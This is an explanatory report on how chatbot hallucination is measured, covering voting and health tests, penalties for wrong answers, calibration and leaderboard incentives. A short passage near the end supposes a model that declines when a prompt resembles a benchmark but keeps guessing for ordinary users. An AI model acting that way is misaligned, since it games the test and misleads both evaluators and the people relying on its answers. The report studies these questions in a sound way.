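Other tests produced even higher and lower error rates. The Dewey Square Group's study found an error rate of 5.1% across all voter questions, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

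| Test (2026) | Questions | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Square Group, October | All voter questions | 5.1% |
| Dewey Square Group, October | Voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules in ten states | 12% wrong or outdated, 29% with incomplete answers included |
| Forum AI, published in May | Elections | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error |

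No single row gives chatbots' error rate on election questions. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes, where outdated answers are most likely, and asked each question only once. If error rates from tests on the same subject can differ by a factor of seven, a trivia test is unlikely to predict the rate for voting questions.

Schaul and Duncan report that The Washington Post tested six chatbots on a task closer to what a busy voter might want. It asked them for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 guides. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The errors often came from websites that also appeared to have used AI, so AI errors may already be returning as sources for answers about voting.

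### Tests on health

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues tested the Google product that Oumi tested, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written criteria for each question and weighted each one from −10 to 10 points. A reply might earn 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the sum of these points divided by the highest possible total, so a dangerous statement can cancel the points for a good one.

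Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions and earned 38.2% of the available points. The 38.2% isn't comparable with Oumi's 91%, because it mainly reflects what the overviews left out. On the criteria for accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and stated errors for 11%. On completeness, the overviews earned only 21.6%. HealthBench's criteria were written for longer chatbot replies, so short overviews were at a disadvantage.

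The measured error rate depended on what the grader checked. When the grader checked only whether an overview contained anything factually incorrect, 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named a specific claim to avoid because it was inaccurate or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. For example, physicians named advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A grader without medical knowledge could easily miss that error, since a two-week interval sounds careful.

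The 22.2% can't be generalized to all health searches because it covers only questions for which physicians foresaw a particular mistake. An error rate from questions that models had already failed has the same weakness. The questions were also longer than typical searches, with a median of 31 words. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

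Google's overviews scored higher on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones, even without counting the criteria about emergencies. When someone described a possible emergency, 94.9% of the overviews told them to seek care with the right urgency. However, 17.6% of the overviews for high-risk questions cited no source that readers could check, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones, though this pattern was weaker for short questions.

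Sources may also falsely reassure readers. Agnoli and colleagues found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, and that overviews without sources scored about as well as those with them. So a test of whether cited pages support an answer, like Oumi's, measures how easily a reader can confirm the answer, but may not show which health answers are right.

### Do models that guess on trivia also guess about health and law?

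If a tendency to guess were a fixed trait of a model, trivia would be an easy way to detect it in any subject. AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues, offers some evidence on whether it is, because its questions cover health and law as well as the humanities, business, software engineering, and science and mathematics.

When the test came out in November 2025, no model led in every field. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering and the humanities, Grok 4 in health and in science and mathematics, and GPT-5.1 in business. Someone who chose the model with the best humanities results would not have chosen the best one for health.

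This doesn't prove that guessing varies by field. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Grok 4 may have led in health because it got more medical questions right, not because it was more likely to decline to answer. To separate the two, researchers could compute each model's hallucination rate in every field and compare the rankings. If guessing is a general tendency, the models that guess most in the humanities should also guess most in health and law.

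Other tests suggest that the habit of guessing is partly general. The leading models in *Honesty over Accuracy* almost never declined to answer medical exam questions, whatever the penalty. But training on a subject can make a model more or less likely to guess about it, as the legal and medical models in PhantomBench showed.

Web search weakens the connection further. GPT-5.5 was among the models that guessed most often on AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of 86%, yet it gave the best answers in the voting test by de la Fuente and colleagues. With search on, it could presumably find a state's official rules and had less need to guess. Its tendency to guess would matter more for a question that no web page answers clearly.

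Developers can also improve a model's answers on one subject without changing its general knowledge. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feed of registration deadlines and polling places that now supplies ChatGPT directly. The organization Democracy Works compiles the feed with election officials. Such a feed could prevent many errors about voting without changing the model's trivia score, though the invented Missouri race shows that it doesn't prevent all of them.

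### Why test on trivia at all?

Trivia is easier to grade than questions about voting or medicine. Each SimpleQA question has one undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, so Oumi could grade thousands of replies with software and repeat the test four months later. For the voting test, researchers compiled the rules of ten states from official sources, and seven analysts graded the answers by hand. New laws and court rulings can make such an answer key outdated within months. For the medical test, physicians wrote 41,180 grading criteria.

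Short factual questions also isolate guessing better than most alternatives. A poor answer to a medical question may come from ignorance, faulty reasoning, an attempt to be brief or a misreading of what the patient wanted. If a model running without search gives the wrong year for a museum, it has either guessed or learned something false, and saying it didn't know would have been better. A developer can use trivia to find out in an afternoon whether a new training method reduces guessing.

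Trivia questions are easy to grade because their answers can be as short as one word, but such short answers leave almost nothing to omit, and omission was the most common fault in the tests on voting and health. For example, a voter may ask a chatbot for the registration deadline and get the right date but no mention of the identification she has to bring. A short-answer test would mark that reply correct, though she could still be turned away.

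## How could a reliability score take the stakes into account?

A test can reflect the stakes by deducting more points for errors that would do more harm. The size of the deduction determines how sure a model should be before it answers and can change which model ranks first. By late 2026, several well-known tests deducted points for errors, but few deducted more for dangerous errors than for harmless ones.

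### The penalty that makes "I don't know" the best answer

When a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The people who design a test can work backwards from the level they want, the *confidence target* *t*. The penalty must make answering worth exactly nothing when the chance of being right equals *t*:

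*t* − (1 − *t*)*L* = 0, so *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A model then does best by answering above the target and declining below it.

The target also expresses a view about stakes. *L* is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, with both measured against getting no answer. Here are some invented cases:

| Confidence target | Penalty | A case where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | An even bet of £1 on the year a museum opened |
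| 75% | 3 | A bus time, where a right answer saves $2 worth of searching and a wrong one costs a $6 taxi ride |
| 90% | 9 | A shop's closing time, where a right answer saves $2 worth of searching and a wrong one wastes an $18 trip |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | A drug dose, where a right answer saves a $5 call to a pharmacist and a wrong one does $5,000 of harm |

Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can create the same incentive without deducting points, by giving full credit for a right answer, a fraction *t* for declining to answer and nothing for an error. They used this version in their prompts because people find it simpler. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

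People often worry that such penalties will make models decline too often, which can happen if whoever sets the penalty considers only the harm from errors. In the drug example, suppose it is 2 a.m., no pharmacist is available, and a right answer is worth $500 to the patient instead of $5. The penalty falls from 1,000 to 10, and the confidence target falls from 99.9% to 91%. A model that is 95% sure should therefore decline in the afternoon but answer at night, even though the question and the dangerous dose are the same.

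### How a larger penalty reorders the models

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, so an extra right answer offsets an extra wrong one. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Those rates imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right and wrong answers therefore rose by about the same 1.8 points, and the two models' index scores were level. If the index had deducted three points for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would have scored −0.6 and Fable 5.1 −4.2.

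A higher penalty for wrong answers would also widen the gap between Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, but Astra led on the index by 44 to 43. Astra's index and its hallucination rate of about 51% imply that it got roughly 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong. With a penalty of 3, Astra would lead by about ten points instead of one.

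The gap is wider among the newest models, because Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses. The table is based on the assumption that Argon answers 60% of the questions correctly. Given its place on the leaderboard, the true figure can't be above about 66%.

| | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
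| Gemini 4 Argon (assumed accuracy) | 60% | 1.6% | 60 | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this assumption, the order changes at a penalty of about 1.8, or a confidence target of 65%. The exact point depends on Argon's accuracy, but at a penalty of 9, Argon would beat Fable 5.2 even if Argon got only 15% of the questions right.

Above a penalty of about 6.6, a model that declines every question also scores higher than Fable 5.2, the model with the most knowledge. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, someone who acts on all of Fable 5.2's answers to such questions without checking them would be better off not asking. This doesn't apply to everyday use, because the questions are ones that models find hard.

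These calculations are limited because they rescore responses the models had already given. Artificial Analysis told the models to answer only if they were confident, but not that an error would lose them 3 or 9 points. A model told about the penalty might have declined to answer more often.

Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring rule an *open rubric*, and stating the rule can change a ranking by itself. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had been more accurate than the cautious GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the researchers told both models that errors cost nothing, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and came out ahead, by 21.8% to 20.2%. It had known slightly more all along. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the average scores of all four larger models, though by very different amounts:

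| Model | Score at a penalty of 1, rule not stated | Score at a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, these models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question. The rescaled scores in the earlier table may therefore be closer than one might hope to what models would get if told the penalty, although no one has tested the newest models this way.

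Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated mainly because of how this affects developers. An accuracy leaderboard discourages techniques such as making a model decline when two of its answers disagree. When the rule was stated, that technique improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers had changed the technique to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining. That result shows that a careful developer can avoid a lower score, but not that the original technique would avoid one.

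Somebody still has to choose *L*, and the choice can favor a product. On the figures above, Anthropic would prefer a penalty of 1 and Google a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single value suits every question. They note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the limit on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for each subject would partly solve this, because a hospital and a quiz website could each apply their own penalty. It wouldn't help when two wrong answers to the same question differ in harm. An elevator limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, but each counts as one wrong answer.

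### Why good calibration can hide dangerous errors

Researchers can also score a model's stated confidence. Two measures are common:

- *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence. For each group, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

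Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and always states 90% confidence:

| | Answers | Right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | 900 | 95% | 5 points | 0.05 |
| Drug interactions | 100 | 45% | 45 points | 0.45 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |

The overall calibration error is zero, although more than half of the answers about drugs are wrong. The museum answers are right slightly more often than the model's stated confidence implies, and there are nine times as many of them, so they exactly offset the overconfidence in the drug answers.

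A second model with the same knowledge might state 95% confidence about museums and 45% about drugs. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is better, at about 0.07, because the Brier score rewards a model for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If it states confidence *p* and its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

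The difference affects the models' scores once each model acts on its confidence. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points. The first model answers everything and scores 900 − 3 × 100 = 600 points. The second declines all the drug questions and scores 855 − 3 × 45 = 720. If neither model ever declined and both wrote in the same flat tone, they would make the same 100 confident errors.

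Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases to show that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has zero calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the highest possible. They were discussing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions whose creators report calibration error alongside accuracy. Most models had calibration errors above 70% on it, so in practice poor calibration and frequent errors went together. Kalai and colleagues add that many users ignore low-confidence warnings, so it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to attach a percentage to it.

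Averages can also hide which errors a safety technique misses. Simhi and colleagues found that some techniques for reducing hallucination in small open models worked well on average but failed disproportionately on high-certainty errors about facts the models knew. They therefore scored the techniques separately on these errors, and a detector built to catch such errors did 1 to 5% better than general-purpose methods. A test designer could likewise report errors about medicines separately instead of averaging them with errors about museums.

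### Counting the errors that people miss

A penalty treats every wrong answer as one that somebody will act on, but people catch some errors. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *v* the chance that a person checks an answer, and *d* the chance that a check exposes an error. The share of all answers that are wrong and slip through is:

*e* × (1 − *v* × *d*)

If 9% of answers are wrong and a check exposes 80% of errors, someone who checks 5% of answers is left with 8.6% of all answers wrong and uncaught. That share falls to 4.7% if they check 60% of answers, and to 1.8% if they check them all. The formula assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often, which is roughly what Yazan and colleagues found when they logged visits to ordinary websites.

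The total harm from one kind of question is the number of answers, times the share that slip through, times the loss from each. In this invented comparison, the error rate is 9% for both kinds:

| | Trivial questions | Consequential questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number asked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share checked | 5% | 60% |
| Errors that slip through | 86,400 | About 47 |
| Loss from each error | $0.50 | $500 |
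| Total loss | $43,200 | $23,400 |

The trivial errors do more harm in total, mainly because there are so many of them and partly because people check them less. The consequential errors would do more harm if each one cost more than about $920. In general, trivial errors do more harm when the ratio of uncaught trivial errors to uncaught consequential ones (here about 1,850 to 1) is larger than the ratio of the loss from one consequential error to the loss from one trivial error.

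Adding up losses like this is debatable. If one of the 47 errors killed someone, few people would accept that any number of wasted half-dollars would be as great a loss. A scorer who shares that view could report severe errors separately, or set a maximum rate for them that applies however well the AI does on other questions.

Under this formula, a model could also improve while its users end up worse off. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 9% to 6%, and people who used to check 60% of answers now check 20%. The share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught rises from 4.7% to 5.0%. Any score based on the model's answers alone would show an improvement. A test would have to include people to detect the problem, and there are no good measurements of *v* and *d* in everyday use.

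For tasks where people quickly notice mistakes, *d* is close to 1 and a heavy penalty makes little sense. A program that crashes as soon as somebody runs it wastes a few minutes, so a coding tool that makes a doubtful attempt is often more useful than one that declines. But with a wrong year for a museum, nearly the whole loss remains, because so few people check it.

### Who scores models this way?

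AA-Omniscience is the most visible test with a penalty for errors, and since its launch in November 2025 it has deducted one point per wrong answer in every field. Kalai and colleagues found the same "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's published report on the model's tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It doesn't quantify the differences, so it can't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

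Artificial Analysis also uses AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, the overall ranking that companies and journalists often quote. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the *non-hallucination rate*, presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate, makes up another 5%.

This combination can penalize a model for knowing more. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9%. If the index adds the two parts, the model gets 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for not hallucinating, or 10.04 in all. Suppose it learned enough to correctly answer another 1% of the questions, all of which it had declined before. Its accuracy points would rise to 8.0. But the same 12% of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination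 rate would rise from 57% to 60% and the second part would fall to 2.0. The total would drop to 10.00, although the model had become more useful and made no new errors. A model that declined every question would also still get 5 of the 15 points. The net score neither penalizes added knowledge in this way nor gives points for declining every question.

A few tests take severity into account. HealthBench does this for health with weighted criteria from physicians. For legal work, Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. Graders compare each document a model produces with the source files, and one *material* hallucination reduces the credit for the task to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. Graders therefore have to judge the stakes of an error, since a harmless slip presumably doesn't count.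 The rule suits legal work, where one invented case can ruin a filing, but it would be far too strict for trivia answers.

Google DeepMind has taken a different approach with Humanity's First Exam, which it launched on 24 November 2026. The test uses 544 prompts to measure whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time instead of just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The company is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still fail. Consistency is a demanding standard because a model that is right 95% of the time would answer the same question correctly ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

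Such a test should reveal occasional failures that a single try would miss, and failures on easy questions may make people trust a model much less. But it measures only how often a model fails, regardless of how much each failure matters, so a model that sometimes gets a child's fever medicine wrong could get the same score as one that sometimes miscounts letters.

Since these scores appeared, developers have moved in different directions:

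- Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy.
- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon reached 4%.
- Anthropic's Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5 and kept the same index score.
- The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index even though its hallucination rate had risen to 50%, because it answered more often when unsure.

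OpenAI and Google may have responded to the penalty or to customers who complained about wrong answers, and no public evidence distinguishes between these explanations. The Anthropic models show that the incentive is still weak. With a penalty of 1, a guess doesn't lower the expected score if it has at least an even chance of being right, and a ranking that combines nine tests can easily hide a rise in guessing on one of them.

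Developers could also train models on a test's published questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average difference was only 0.2 points, so there is little sign of such training. The comparison would not detect subtler gaming, however. A model might learn to decline to answer when a prompt looks like this test but still guess for ordinary users, and its public and private scores would match.

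### What if nobody tells the model the stakes?

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An open rubric therefore tests whether a model can follow a stated rule, which is different from recognizing that a question is dangerous. They suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure that recognition if the scores reflected the harm in each context, but note that harms are hard to assess.

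Two informal tests suggest that the wording of an instruction matters at least as much as any number in it. In *Why Telling an LLM to Be Careful Doesn't Work*, Grandon reported that models from Google's small Gemma family never abstained when prompts threatened a penalty. In *Calling the AI bluff* (2026), Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, asked 16 models to extract details such as a price or an author from web pages that lacked the detail but contained a decoy, such as an old price. The models invented 70.7% of the missing details. When the prompt included the plain instruction "Do not guess", the share fell to 20.2%.

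Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 inventions on 36 pages to one, while Solar Pro 4 went from 35 to 19. The marketplace ran each model only once, and seeing that a web page lacks a price is probably easier than recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge. Still, a user who wants a more careful answer may do better to ask for one plainly than to devise a scoring rule.

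Researchers could test whether models infer the stakes by asking for the same fact and changing only its use. They could ask for the daily limit of a little-known medicine, once for a crossword clue and once for a patient about to take it. A model that responds to stakes should decline more often in the second case when it is unsure. It should answer just as often when it is sure, because otherwise it has merely learned to avoid medical questions.

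Even a model that did this well could misjudge the stakes when someone gives no reason for asking or later reuses a crossword answer. If it always assumed the stakes were high, it would again abstain too often.

A model can also give its best guess when it is unsure and mark only those answers as doubtful. This leaves the error rate *e* unchanged but can lead people to check more of the answers that are likely to be wrong. For example, suppose 9% of a model's answers are wrong, and the model marks 20% of its answers as doubtful, including two-thirds of the wrong ones. If people check 60% of the marked answers and 5% of the rest, and a check exposes 80% of errors, then 6.0% of all answers are undetected errors. People check 16% of the answers in total. If they spread the same amount of checking evenly over all answers, 7.8% would be undetected errors.

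Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and declined ignores hedges such as "I would guess". A test with only these three grades would count a hedged wrong answer the same as a confident one, so a developer would gain nothing on the leaderboard by adding hedges.
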